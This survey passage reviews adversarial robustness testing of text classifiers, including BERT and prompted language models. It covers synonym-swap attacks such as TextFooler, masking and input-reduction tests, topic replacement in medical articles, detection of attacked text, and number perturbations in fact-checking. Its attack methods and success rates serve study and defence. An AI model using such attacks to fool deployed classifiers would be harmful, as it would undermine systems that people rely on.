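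To find more convincing failures, Xu and colleagues built an attack from the 50 words with the highest κ. It tries these words at different positions in a text and, from the versions the classifier mislabels, picks a fluent one that is similar to the original. It succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR reviews. The researchers then asked people whether the attacked texts still had their original label.

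| Original label preserved, according to readers | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80% | 69% |
| CLARE, an attack based on a masked language model | 82% | 83% |
| Attack with one high-κ word | 87% | 93% |

If the rated texts are typical, the one-word attack causes errors without changing the true label in about 72% of correctly labelled AG News texts (0.827 × 0.87) and 87% of MR reviews (0.935 × 0.93). The replacements preserve the label more than the meaning. They are seldom synonyms, and readers rated the texts' similarity to the originals at only 3.47 out of 5 for AG News and 4.02 for MR.

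Much of the dispute between Hauser and colleagues and Xu and colleagues comes from their different criteria for a valid attack. Few attacks passed when Hauser and colleagues checked whether every swap kept the meaning, but most passed when Xu and colleagues checked whether the correct label stayed the same. Changing "arthritis patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia" alters the facts but hardly the topic of a news report, so a topic classifier should still give the same answer. The low success rates under strict limits show that BERT copes fairly well with close replacements, but not that it copes with all label-preserving changes. The title *BERT is Robust!* overstates the result if it is read as covering all such changes.

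Even under strict limits, TFAdjusted caused BERT to misclassify 5% to 15% of the texts. Some of these failures are hard to deny, such as the one caused by changing "film" to "films". It is uncertain how many of the other examples are equally sound, given the doubts about the grammar check. Hauser and colleagues argue that an attack success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples would be more valuable than one of 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

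### Prompted language models

The success rates above come mainly from fine-tuned BERT models and older networks, so they can't be carried over to a large language model that classifies from a prompt. Such a model was trained on far more words and hasn't been fine-tuned on the dataset, whose word patterns it might otherwise exploit. Both differences could make it more robust to synonym swaps, but it may also be sensitive to wording in ways that BERT is not.

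*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) designs attacks on language models that label texts from an instruction alone. *CluCERT* (2025) gives the example of a language model that changes its sentiment label when "polite" replaces "thoughtful". It is still difficult to judge whether such a swap keeps the meaning. "Polite" is fainter praise than "thoughtful" in many contexts, so a tester would need the whole sentence and a reader's judgement before counting the changed label as an error. One example also does not show how often such changes happen.

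Random synonym swaps make classifiers look less vulnerable than searches for damaging swaps do. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) tested a method for detecting AI-generated text by replacing a growing share of words with random WordNet synonyms. Accuracy fell gradually as the share rose, and paraphrasing whole sentences reduced it more. A synonym in the wrong sense matters less than usual in this task because it makes the sentence worse but doesn't change whether a person or an AI first wrote it.

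The criticism of the swaps remains more relevant than the success rates, because a word's nearest neighbours are the same whichever classifier is under attack, and researchers still use them. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify connected texts such as linked documents, uses TextFooler as its main word-level attack and describes it as preserving the original meaning. In work on certification, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both define a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance. These lists can contain the same kinds of wrong synonyms as TextFooler's, and they may omit good ones that lie further away.

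### What a valid flip shows

If readers agree that a synonym swap leaves a text's correct label unchanged, but the classifier's prediction changes, the classifier has failed an invariance test on that text. When the swap was found by searching for one that changes the prediction, the failure is evidence only about the classifier's worst-case behavior.

The failure can have at least two causes. The new word may be so rare in the training data that the classifier has learned little about it, much as with a typo. Or the classifier may treat one of the two words as a surface cue, tying it to a label for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In a likely example from Xu and colleagues, putting "online" into business news repeatedly made the classifier label it as technology news.

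Rare words seem to explain a large part of TextFooler's success. Hauser and colleagues found that the words it replaced on AG News occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, while the replacements occurred a median of 18 times. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. For BERT-Attack, the medians on AG News were much closer, at 585 and 344, so the changes it causes to the classifier's predictions need another explanation.

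Hauser and colleagues also checked whether the words TextFooler removed from AG News texts, and those it inserted, were relatively more frequent in texts with the correct label than in texts with any other label. This was true of 67% of the removed words and 25% of the inserted ones. The researchers emphasise that the inserted words are often more typical of another class, but with four classes, 25% is about what one would expect by chance. TextFooler may therefore succeed mainly by removing evidence for the correct label, without adding much evidence for a wrong one.

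When a synonym swap changes a prediction and the replacement is rare in the training data, a tester can try a more common synonym in the same place. If only the rare word changes the prediction, this suggests that the classifier is unfamiliar with that word. If the common synonym also changes it, the tester can make the same swap in other texts. If the predictions keep moving towards the same label, the classifier may be relying on a surface cue.

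Retraining can reduce the failures, but the evidence is mixed. Jin and colleagues added successful attacks to BERT's training data, which raised its accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the idea with five training runs per dataset and found no significant change in robustness. Hauser and colleagues instead trained on text in which the words that mattered most to the model were randomly replaced using the adjusted word vectors. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no effect on clean accuracy. Training on one-word changes also cut the success rate of Xu and colleagues' own attack on AG News from 82.7% to 33.7%.

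Whether a swap keeps the meaning matters even more in training than in testing. If a swap changes the correct label but the training data keeps the old one, the classifier learns to ignore a difference it should respond to. Held-out accuracy may not reveal this problem, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with antonyms.

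## Masking and replacing key terms

Much of the argument over synonym attacks is about whether the new word means the same as the old one. Masking avoids this problem because the tester hides a term and doesn't need a synonym for it.

How a classifier should respond to a masked term depends on whether the term is evidence for the label. Suppose a classifier tags medical articles by study design, and one article contains the sentence "We randomly assigned 100 cataract patients to two anaesthetics." The word "cataract" gives the topic, which is at most a surface cue for the design, so masking it should not change the label *randomised trial*. Masking "randomly assigned", which is the evidence for the label, should lower the classifier's confidence or change its answer, unless the rest of the article supplies the same evidence. A classifier that drops the label only when "cataract" is masked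 is relying on the wrong term. The tester therefore has to decide which terms are evidence before running the test.

### Four ways to hide a term

The table shows the common operators, applied to the drug name in the note "Patient takes 5 mg warfarin daily, reports no bleeding".

| Operator | Result | What the classifier can still use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | takes 5 mg daily | Only the other words | The remaining words may form a sentence with a new meaning |
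| Mask token | takes 5 mg [MASK] daily | The position of the gap | The classifier may not have learned to handle the token |
| Typed placeholder | takes 5 mg [DRUG] daily | The position and the kind of term | A new symbol means little to a model that never trained on it |
| Replacement of the same type | takes 5 mg amlodipine daily | An ordinary sentence about another drug | The new term has associations of its own and may change the label |

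Deleting a word can create evidence as well as remove it. If a tester deletes "no" from "the patient reports no bleeding", the remaining text is evidence for *urgent*. Replacing "no" with a mask token only makes the note unclear, because the missing word could be "no" or "heavy".

Replacement gives the most natural text but needs the most care. If a medication note lists a dose of 5 mg a day, changing the drug name to amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, keeps the note routine because 5 mg is an ordinary dose. Changing it to digoxin, a heart drug, would turn the dose into a dangerous overdose. Either replacement would do for a classifier that only has to recognise that the text is a medication note.

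In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways to hide tokens from a classifier. The first two delete the tokens or replace them with the mask token. The third, an attention mask, stops the other tokens from drawing on the hidden ones. The fourth sets the hidden tokens' vectors to zero. The fifth has a language model propose words for the gaps and combines the classifier's predictions for the completed texts. They hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in SST2 and SNLI texts and measured how far the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa fell. Every technique hid the same tokens, so any difference in the drop came from the technique.

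The mask token and the attention mask reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on SST2, setting vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did, and with RoBERTa, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did. Filling the gap with plausible words often left accuracy more than ten points below that of the best technique. As with BERT's candidates for synonym swaps, a word that fits the gap can point to the opposite label. The comparison did not cover typed placeholders or replacing a term with a chosen one of the same type.

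A prompted language model often has no trained mask token. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) mentions a simple substitute, which is to replace the term with [REDACTED] and explain the marker in the prompt.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A changed label is a crude result, since a classifier's confidence can fall a long way before its answer changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two finer measures. Let y be the label that the classifier gives the full text x, and let r be the words under test:

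comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | only r)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the label's probability when the chosen words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept. If the prediction depends on those words, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Sufficiency is easy to misread because a low score means that the words are sufficient.

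Suppose the classifier gives the cataract sentence a probability of 0.90 for *randomised trial*.

| Words under test | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "randomly assigned" | 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| "cataract" | 0.88 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 |

These are the scores a tester would hope for. Suppose the next sentence also describes the study as "a randomised trial". Removing "randomly assigned" alone might lower the probability only to 0.87, so the phrase's comprehensiveness would be 0.03 and its sufficiency would still be 0.05. Low scores on both measures suggest that another part of the text supplies the same evidence. A tester who looked only at comprehensiveness would wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use the phrase.

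Either score can be negative, which means the classifier became more confident with less text. Researchers calculate the scores in different ways. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses the probability of the true label instead of the predicted one, which changes the score for texts that the classifier gets wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the measures to language models and subtracts logarithms of probabilities. On that scale, a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 counts the same as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, because both halve the probability. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) calls the two measures widely adopted.

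DeYoung and colleagues used the measures to compare ways of ranking words by importance. For each ranking, they removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the scores, then repeated the test keeping only those tokens. The table gives the results for a BERT-based classifier on long film reviews and on e-SNLI. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how much each token contributes when the network combines them.

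| Ranking | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Readers need the random row to interpret the others. A sufficiency of 0.389 is the best result on e-SNLI but would be poor for the reviews, where random words score 0.330. On e-SNLI, the words with the highest attention weights preserved the prediction less well than random words did.

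On the film reviews, attention weights most closely matched the words people had marked as evidence. LIME matched those words much less closely but scored better on both measures. The words a reader would pick can therefore differ from the words a classifier depends on, and masking the reader's words is a way to find out how much.

### Input reduction

A low sufficiency score means that the classifier can keep its answer with only a few words, even if those words don't justify it. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed how little such words can justify the answer by using input reduction, a procedure that removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. The researchers added a beam search to find the shortest possible texts.

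They tested three models that predate BERT. One answered questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), one labelled SNLI pairs, and one answered questions about pictures (VQA). They shortened only the questions and the SNLI hypotheses, leaving the paragraph, premise or picture intact. One SQuAD question was about what Tesla, the inventor, spent Astor's money on. The model gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The sufficiency of "did" is therefore 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is an excellent score even though the word alone doesn't convey the question.

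For each task, the researchers took 200 examples that the models had got right and reduced them only in ways that left the models' answers unchanged. They then asked crowd workers to answer the reduced examples.

| Task | Average words left | People's score, full text | People's score, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, hypothesis follows | 1.50 for all SNLI pairs | 76.4% | 27.7% |
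| SNLI, neither | | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1% | 40.6% |

Feng and colleagues' description of the reduced texts as nonsensical is fair for most of the table, but not for the contradictions. People still labeled 60.6% of those correctly, well above the third expected from guessing among three labels. For example, if a premise describes people dancing, the single word "sleeping" is a reasonable contradiction of it.

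In one reduction example, a paragraph described where each of two football teams had practised, and the question was about the Broncos. The procedure removed "Broncos" first because it was ranked as the least important word. Nobody could then tell which team the question meant, but the model gave the same answer with almost the same confidence. A classifier makes the same error when its prediction does not change after the decisive evidence is removed.

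Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to overconfidence, since ordinary training never rewards a model for being unsure about a meaningless text. Surface cues in the data may also contribute. When they gave reduced SNLI texts to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time, which would be surprising if each model reacted arbitrarily to fragments.

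As a remedy, they continued training the models on ordinary examples while rewarding them for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers to reduced examples. Accuracy on full texts barely changed, but the reduction procedure stopped earlier, leaving an average of 4.97 words on SQuAD and 2.20 on SNLI. The Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's score on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Training on texts shortened at random to the same lengths had no such effect.

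The researchers report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the input is a single text. It is less clear how strongly the finding applies to current models, because the three networks are old and two of the tasks do not involve choosing from a fixed set of labels.

### When the classifier reacts to the gap itself

A serious objection to every masking test is that masked text is unlike anything in the training data, so a prediction may change because the text is unfamiliar rather than because the word is missing. BERT's original training hides about 15% of tokens, while a sufficiency test may hide 95%. Fine-tuning on complete texts can also erase what a model learned about the mask token.

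Madsen and colleagues found direct evidence of the problem. They fine-tuned RoBERTa in the usual way and then masked every token in the test texts. The models did worse than they would have by always choosing the most frequent label, which is the best policy when only the length of the text is left.

Hase and colleagues accept the objection but explain the problem differently. They argue that when words are removed from the input to one trained classifier and its prediction changes, the removal is clearly the cause. In their view, the problem is that the new prediction depends on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights. They imagine a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, the tester replaces it with the mask token, so every test compares the model's output for the word with its output for a lone mask token. The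 model never saw a lone mask token with a label, so its output for that input doesn't reflect what it learned from the data.

The easiest way to check whether the gaps themselves cause the drop is to mask the same number of randomly chosen words and compare the two results. If the probability of *randomised trial* falls by 0.60 without "randomly assigned" and by 0.05 without two other words, the gaps themselves can't explain the difference. This control is imperfect because random words are often "the" or "of", and removing those may affect the prediction less than removing a verb. Choosing control words of the same part of speech as the key terms would make the comparison fairer.

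A more thorough approach is to retrain the model. An early version removes the supposedly important words from the training data, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Madsen and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, that the choice of words to remove can leak the correct label and, above all, that it measures a different model from the one in use.

Both research groups therefore train the classifier on masked text from the start, so that the model they test is also the model in use. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but with between 50% and 95% of its tokens hidden at random. Texts with different labels look alike once most of their words are hidden, so the classifier does best by lowering its confidence and relying on how common each label is, which is the behaviour a masking test needs.

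In their experiments, this training made accuracy on masked text up to 22.9 points more robust and nearly erased the differences between the masking techniques. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Madsen and colleagues masked half the texts in each training batch, at rates from 0% to 100%, and found no loss of accuracy on 16 datasets, although training took up to about twice as long. They also used a statistical test to check whether the model's internal vectors for masked texts resembled those it normally produced. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. Passing does not prove that masked texts are familiar to the model, because the test can miss a difference.

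Training on masked text also lowered comprehensiveness scores. For BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal did the most damage. The words they found scored 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on masked text. They think this suggests that unfamiliar input inflates the score, because it is easier to find a strange fragment that disrupts a model not trained on masked text. This is plausible, but the two sets of models may also rely on different words, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

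*When Explainability Meets Privacy* uses a gentler form of masking that needs no retraining. It randomly sets some entries in a word's vector to zero instead of removing the whole word. If a word's importance is 0.8, each entry is kept with a probability of 0.8 in the sufficiency test and 0.2 in the comprehensiveness test. This avoids abrupt gaps, but partly zeroed vectors, like inputs with missing words, still differ from what the model was trained on.

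This objection is weaker when the prediction stays the same, because a classifier that gives the right label with "cataract" masked has done so despite the odd text. Input reduction still gives reason for caution, since a model may also keep its answer when the remaining text no longer supports it.

### Replacing the topic of medical articles

Another way to avoid strange gaps is to replace each term with a different one of the same type. Ming and colleagues did this on a large scale with the study-design classifier that had missed a randomised trial of eye anaesthesia. The classifier can give an article several of its 61 labels. The researchers kept 33,205 of their 166,192 articles for testing.

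The test works in three steps:

1. Software finds the medical terms in the article and matches them to a database of biomedical concepts.
2. The tester selects terms from six groups that should not affect the study design: drugs and chemicals, anatomy, disorders, genes, places and physiology.
3. The tester replaces 30%, 50% or 100% of these terms, either with synonyms or with different concepts of the same type. Words about study design stay as they are.

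The most severe setting replaces every selected term with a different concept and then deletes, inserts or swaps words at random. The table shows the original classifier's micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 in this setting, which are calculated after pooling the decisions about all labels and articles.

| | Original articles | Severest setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.677 | 0.649 | −0.028 |
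| Recall | 0.658 | 0.513 | −0.145 |
| F1 | 0.668 | 0.573 | −0.095 |

The classifier mostly failed by missing labels, and seldom by adding wrong ones. The attack success rate was 25.41%, which here means that the classifier lost about a quarter of the correct labels it had found before the edits. Recall fell by slightly less, 22%, from 0.658 to 0.513, because the classifier also found some correct labels only after the edits. It kept 0.658 × (1 − 0.2541) = 0.491 of all correct labels, so the new ones must make up about 2% (0.513 − 0.491).

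The 25.41% fall cannot be attributed entirely to topical cues. Ming and colleagues intended the random word edits to leave the labels intact, but such edits can disturb even a classifier that ignores the topic. The milder settings show more clearly that the topic affects the classifier's predictions, since F1 fell further as the share of replaced terms rose, and replacing terms with different concepts lowered it more than replacing them with synonyms.

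Even without the random edits, the replacements are not quite ordinary text. For example, the bladder tumour in the sentence about diet appeared as "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV", a database phrase that few authors would write in an abstract. The odd wording may cause some of the fall, so the objection about unfamiliar input also applies here, though less strongly.

#### What the two kinds of training changed

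Ming and colleagues then trained three new versions of the classifier. They used typed placeholders, such as [DISORDER], only at this stage. For masked-entity training, they replaced terms from the six groups with these placeholders in half the training articles and left the other half unchanged, so the classifier learned from both kinds of text.

Domain-adversarial training leaves the text alone and works on the model's internal vectors. A second classifier uses the same encoder to predict which of 53 topic headings an article has, such as *Animals* or *Cardiovascular Diseases*. In normal training, the encoder would change in the direction that helps this second classifier. Here the training procedure reverses that direction, so the encoder learns vectors from which the topic is hard to recover but the study design is not. The strength of the reversed signal grows during training:

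λ(p) = 0.5 × (2 ÷ (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1)

Here p is the share of the maximum training time that has passed. The strength is 0 at the start, about 0.23 after a tenth of the time and 0.49 by halfway. This gradual increase lets the encoder learn something useful before the strength gets high. The researchers left out topic headings from branches that also contain study designs, because hiding those headings would have harmed the main task.

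| Training | F1, original articles | F1, severest setting | Fall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.668 | 0.573 | 0.095 | 25.41% |
| Masked-entity | 0.668 | 0.601 | 0.067 | 20.55% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 0.095 | 25.31% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 0.067 | 19.94% |

Masking accounts for nearly all the gain in robustness. Domain-adversarial training alone barely changed the attack success rate, though it gave slightly better scores on the original articles and the best-calibrated probabilities. The combined results support Ming and colleagues' description of the two methods as complementary, but that description makes adversarial training sound more useful against topic changes than it was.

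The fall in the attack success rate should also be read with care, because that rate does not count wrongly added labels. The version with both kinds of training assigns labels more freely. On the original articles, its recall was higher than the original classifier's (0.691 against 0.658) and its precision was lower (0.652 against 0.677). Such a classifier will lose fewer correct labels after any edit. There was also a real improvement, since F1 in the most severe setting rose by 0.031, and so did the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on the classification threshold.

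Masking every training article, rather than half of them, lowered F1 to 0.661 on the original articles and 0.591 in the most severe setting. Ming and colleagues suggest that heavy masking removes useful cues. It also leaves no ordinary disease and drug names in the training data for this task, so the original articles differ from those the classifier was trained on.

#### Where the topic is evidence

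The effect varied greatly between labels. For randomised trials in humans, F1 fell by 0.192 with the original classifier and by 0.101 after masked-entity training. It fell little for cohort studies and meta-analyses, which authors usually name outright. Every version of the classifier did badly on case reports. A case report describes a single patient, and phrases such as "a 45-year-old man" are good evidence for the label even though they name no study design.

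One article describes a randomised trial in pigs. The original classifier correctly gave the label for veterinary randomised trials a probability of 0.559, but the version with both kinds of training gave it only 0.495 and missed it. The second classifier's training had treated *Animals* as a topic to hide, but animals are part of this label's definition. In a task with 61 labels, a tester therefore has to sort terms into cues and evidence separately for each label.

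Ming and colleagues tested only whether labels stay the same when the topic changes. They did not mask words such as "randomised" and "prospective" to check whether support for the label falls. They found that the version with both kinds of training was more likely to correct an earlier mistake when the article contained the label's name, and that such names contributed more to its predictions on a gradient-based measure. This fits the idea that the training shifted reliance towards study-design words, but masking those words would test it directly. The results also come from a single encoder.

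### Using masks to detect attacked text

Masking can also help to find texts that someone has already altered to fool a classifier. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from earlier findings that attacked texts tend to lie close to the boundary between two labels, where small changes have large effects. If so, hiding a word should move the model's internal representation further for an attacked text than for an ordinary one. Their method has four steps:

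1. Average the vectors from the model's last layer to get one vector, e, for the whole text.
2. Rank the words by importance, using gradients, and take the top 20.
3. Mask each of these words separately and calculate the new vector, e′. The sensitivity of the word is 1 minus the cosine similarity of e and e′, so it is 0 if the direction of the vector stays the same.
4. Pass the sensitivities and importance scores, in the order of the words, to a small recurrent network that labels the text as attacked or clean.

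Tuck and Verma tested this on AG News, IMDB and Yelp with RoBERTa and DeBERTa encoders. They used TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which alters characters, and kept only the successful attacks. The average sensitivity was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for clean ones. The ratio of attacked to clean sensitivity, averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset, encoder and attack, was 1.93.

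Masking 20 random words gave almost the same ratio, 1.88. Attacked texts therefore seem to be unstable throughout, not only at the words the attack changed. Random masking is also a weaker contrast than it may seem, because the average AG News text has only 43 words, so 20 random words will include many important ones.

The choice of words did matter for detection. The table averages the published accuracies over the three datasets and two encoders. TextShield is an existing gradient-based detector that Tuck and Verma had to rebuild because its code was not available. The sharpness detector measures how steeply the classifier's loss can rise near a text.

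| Detector | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, words ranked by gradient | 89.4% | 83.2% | 92.9% |
| GPS, random words | 78.3% | 71.0% | 83.4% |
| TextShield | 86.1% | 81.0% | 85.4% |
| Sharpness | 87.0% | 85.1% | 84.9% |

Tuck and Verma state that the method achieves over 85% accuracy, which is true on average but not for five of the 18 combinations, all with BERT-Attack. The lowest accuracy is 75.5%, for DeBERTa on IMDB. Against BERT-Attack, the sharpness detector did better on average than this method.

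The detector usually worked on datasets and attacks it was not trained on. When trained on Yelp, it reached an F1 of 0.878 on IMDB, and when trained on TextFooler, it reached 0.839 on BERT-Attack. But when trained on DeepWordBug, it reached only 0.649 on BERT-Attack, so a detector trained only on altered characters is poor at detecting altered words. The method also needs labelled examples of attacks and access to the model's gradients. It requires only modest computation, since masking five words gave over 98% of the performance of masking 50.

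The objection about unfamiliar input is weak here because the detector compares shifts in the vector between attacked and clean texts, and both contain the same mask tokens. The detector doesn't treat a shift as proof that a word was important.

The accuracies come from data with as many attacked texts as clean ones, and real traffic is rarely like that. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are attacks, and a detector classifies 90% of the attacked texts and 90% of the clean ones correctly. It flags 90 attacks and 990 clean texts, so only one in twelve flagged texts is an attack. Ordinary typos could make this worse. DeepWordBug's edits look like typos, and comparing successful attacks with clean text does not show whether the detector can tell the two apart.

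## Corrupting numbers and units

Changing a number usually leaves no visible sign, unlike masking a term, which leaves a gap. "Patient takes 50 mg warfarin daily, reports no bleeding" is as well formed as the original note with 5 mg, and is only one character longer. Most typos that small barely change the meaning, but this extra zero multiplies the dose by ten. Conversely, "five milligrams" looks very different from "5 mg" but means the same thing.

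### What each edit does to the quantity

A quantity q is a number n multiplied by the size of its unit u:

q = n × u

An edit preserves the quantity if n′ × u′ = n × u. For example, replacing 5 mg with 0.005 g preserves it because a gram is 1,000 mg. The correct label stays the same unless the edit moves the quantity across a threshold that the label depends on. The table shows the common operators applied to the dose in the warfarin note.

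| Operator | Edited dose | Quantity | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | five milligrams | Same | Routine |
| Added decimal zero | 5.0 mg | Same | Routine |
| Equivalent unit | 0.005 g | Same | Routine |
| Approximation | about 5 mg | Nearly the same | Routine |
| Range around the value | 4 to 6 mg | Less precise | Routine |
| Range elsewhere | 40 to 60 mg | About tenfold | Urgent |
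| Small change of value | 6 mg | 20% more | Very likely routine |
| Large change of value | 50 mg | Tenfold | Urgent |
| Changed unit | 5 g | Thousandfold | Urgent |
| Changed time unit | 5 mg hourly | 24 times as much per day | Urgent |
| Sign change | −5 mg | Impossible | Routine, if the minus sign is a stray dash |
| Masked digits | # mg | Unknown | Impossible to tell |

A sign change is a poor test for doses, which cannot be negative. It works better for profits, temperatures or changes in weight, where a minus sign reverses the meaning.

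Testers can use some of these operators with either the old value or a new one. For example, they can write "five milligrams" for an invariance test and "fifty milligrams" for a sensitivity test. Both versions spell out the number, so any difference between the results must come from the value.

### How a tokeniser splits a number

A subword tokeniser treats numbers like words, keeping common ones whole and splitting the rest. Suppose its vocabulary contains 5, 50, 500 and 49, along with the continuation pieces "-0" and "-99". Then 5 and 50 are unrelated tokens, and nothing in the input shows that they share a digit. The number 5000 becomes "500" and "-0", while 4999 becomes "49" and "-99", so the two have no token in common even though they differ by only 0.02%.

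Other tokenisers give each digit its own token or group up to three digits into one. With single digits, the model has to infer from position that the 5 in 50 is worth ten times the 5 in 5. With groups of three counted from the left, 1234 becomes "123" and "4", and 12345 becomes "123" and "45", so the same first token stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second. Adding a thousands separator also changes the groups.

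Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, measured how much of a number's value survives this step. They trained a small network to pick the largest of five numbers from the vectors that existing models produce for them, then tested it on numbers it had not seen in training. With BERT's vectors and numbers up to 9,999, the network was right 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The vectors therefore contain some information about size, but not enough for reliable comparisons. Models that build their vectors from characters did better, and Wallace and colleagues suspect that BERT's subword splits caused its lower score. Networks trained this way also did badly on numbers outside their training range.

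### Early tests of numerical reasoning

A year earlier, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, had tested whether inference classifiers take quantities into account. They took sentences from a collection of algebra problems as premises and generated the hypotheses by rule:

- For "follows", they changed a number and put "more than" or "less than" in front of it. If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he has less than 750 pounds.
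- For "contradicts", they either changed the number or added "more than" or "less than" to the original number.
- For "neither", they swapped the premise and hypothesis of a "follows" pair. If Tim has less than 750 pounds, he may or may not have 350.

Annotators judged 98% of a sample to be trivial for people. The six models, all of which predate BERT, scored between 63.5% and 74.2% on ordinary MNLI pairs, but only 21.2% to 31.3% on the 7,596 numerical ones, below the 33% expected from guessing. The model with the highest MNLI score had the lowest numerical score.

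Scores below chance suggest that a misleading cue influenced the models. Naik and colleagues examined 4,337 errors shared by the best and worst models, and in 78.3% of them both models wrongly predicted "follows". The rules leave most words unchanged, so the two sentences overlap heavily, and the models associated this overlap with the "follows" label. Most of the other errors were "follows" pairs that the models classified as contradictions. The researchers suggest that crowd workers often use "more than" and "less than" when writing contradictions, which would make these phrases a surface cue.

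Wallace and colleagues got a more favourable result with a model that answers questions about a paragraph, such as how long the shortest field goal was. Its F1 was 67.7 on questions that ask for the largest or smallest item. Adding a number from 1 to 20 to the figures in the text lowered F1 only to 64.1, but multiplying the figures by a number from 11 to 100 lowered it to 32.0. Writing out numbers up to 20 in words lowered it to 63.8, and writing out those from 21 to 100 lowered it to 46.1. The model could compare the kinds of number it had trained on, but this ability did not extend far beyond them.

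Models sometimes misread a number before comparing it with anything. In *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had the language model T5 write equations for school mathematics problems. When they changed "192" to "one hundred and ninety-two", T5 wrote 92. When they changed "698" to "698.0", it wrote 688. Neither edit changed the quantity, so T5 failed both invariance tests.

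### Checking claims against evidence

A fact-checking model that receives a claim with some evidence and answers "true" or "false" is a text classifier with two labels. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) uses claims from QuanTemp, a dataset of real claims about quantities with evidence from fact-checking sources. It changes the numbers in the claims but not the evidence.

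They used six types of perturbation. Three of them (writing the number in another form, adding "about" and giving a range) each have one version that keeps the value and one that changes it. The other three always count as making the claim false. They put a minus sign in front of the number, replace it with a random number of the same length, or mask each of its characters with "#". In one example, the unemployment rate is 3.5% in the evidence and "six percent" in the edited claim.

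A true claim can therefore stay true or become false, but a false claim always stays false. The same researchers explained this choice in an earlier study, *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025). A claim can be false for several reasons, so correcting its number may not make it true.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for claims that were true before the edit. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, by training small added matrices while its original weights stayed fixed. The last row is a hypothetical model that always answers "false".

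| Model | No edit | Same value, new form | Changed value, new form | Minus sign | Masked | All label-changing edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1 | 81.4 | 86.1 | 39.2 | 17.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 86.4 | 87.4 | 69.6 | 27.3 | 8.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited claims | 95.8 | 95.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on all six types | 93.2 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
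| Always "false" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These figures come from single runs, and the minus-sign column covers only 52 claims. Aarnes and Setty also left out answers in the wrong format. This hardly affects GPT-5.4 Pro, but it removes 17.9% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's answers to the label-changing edits.

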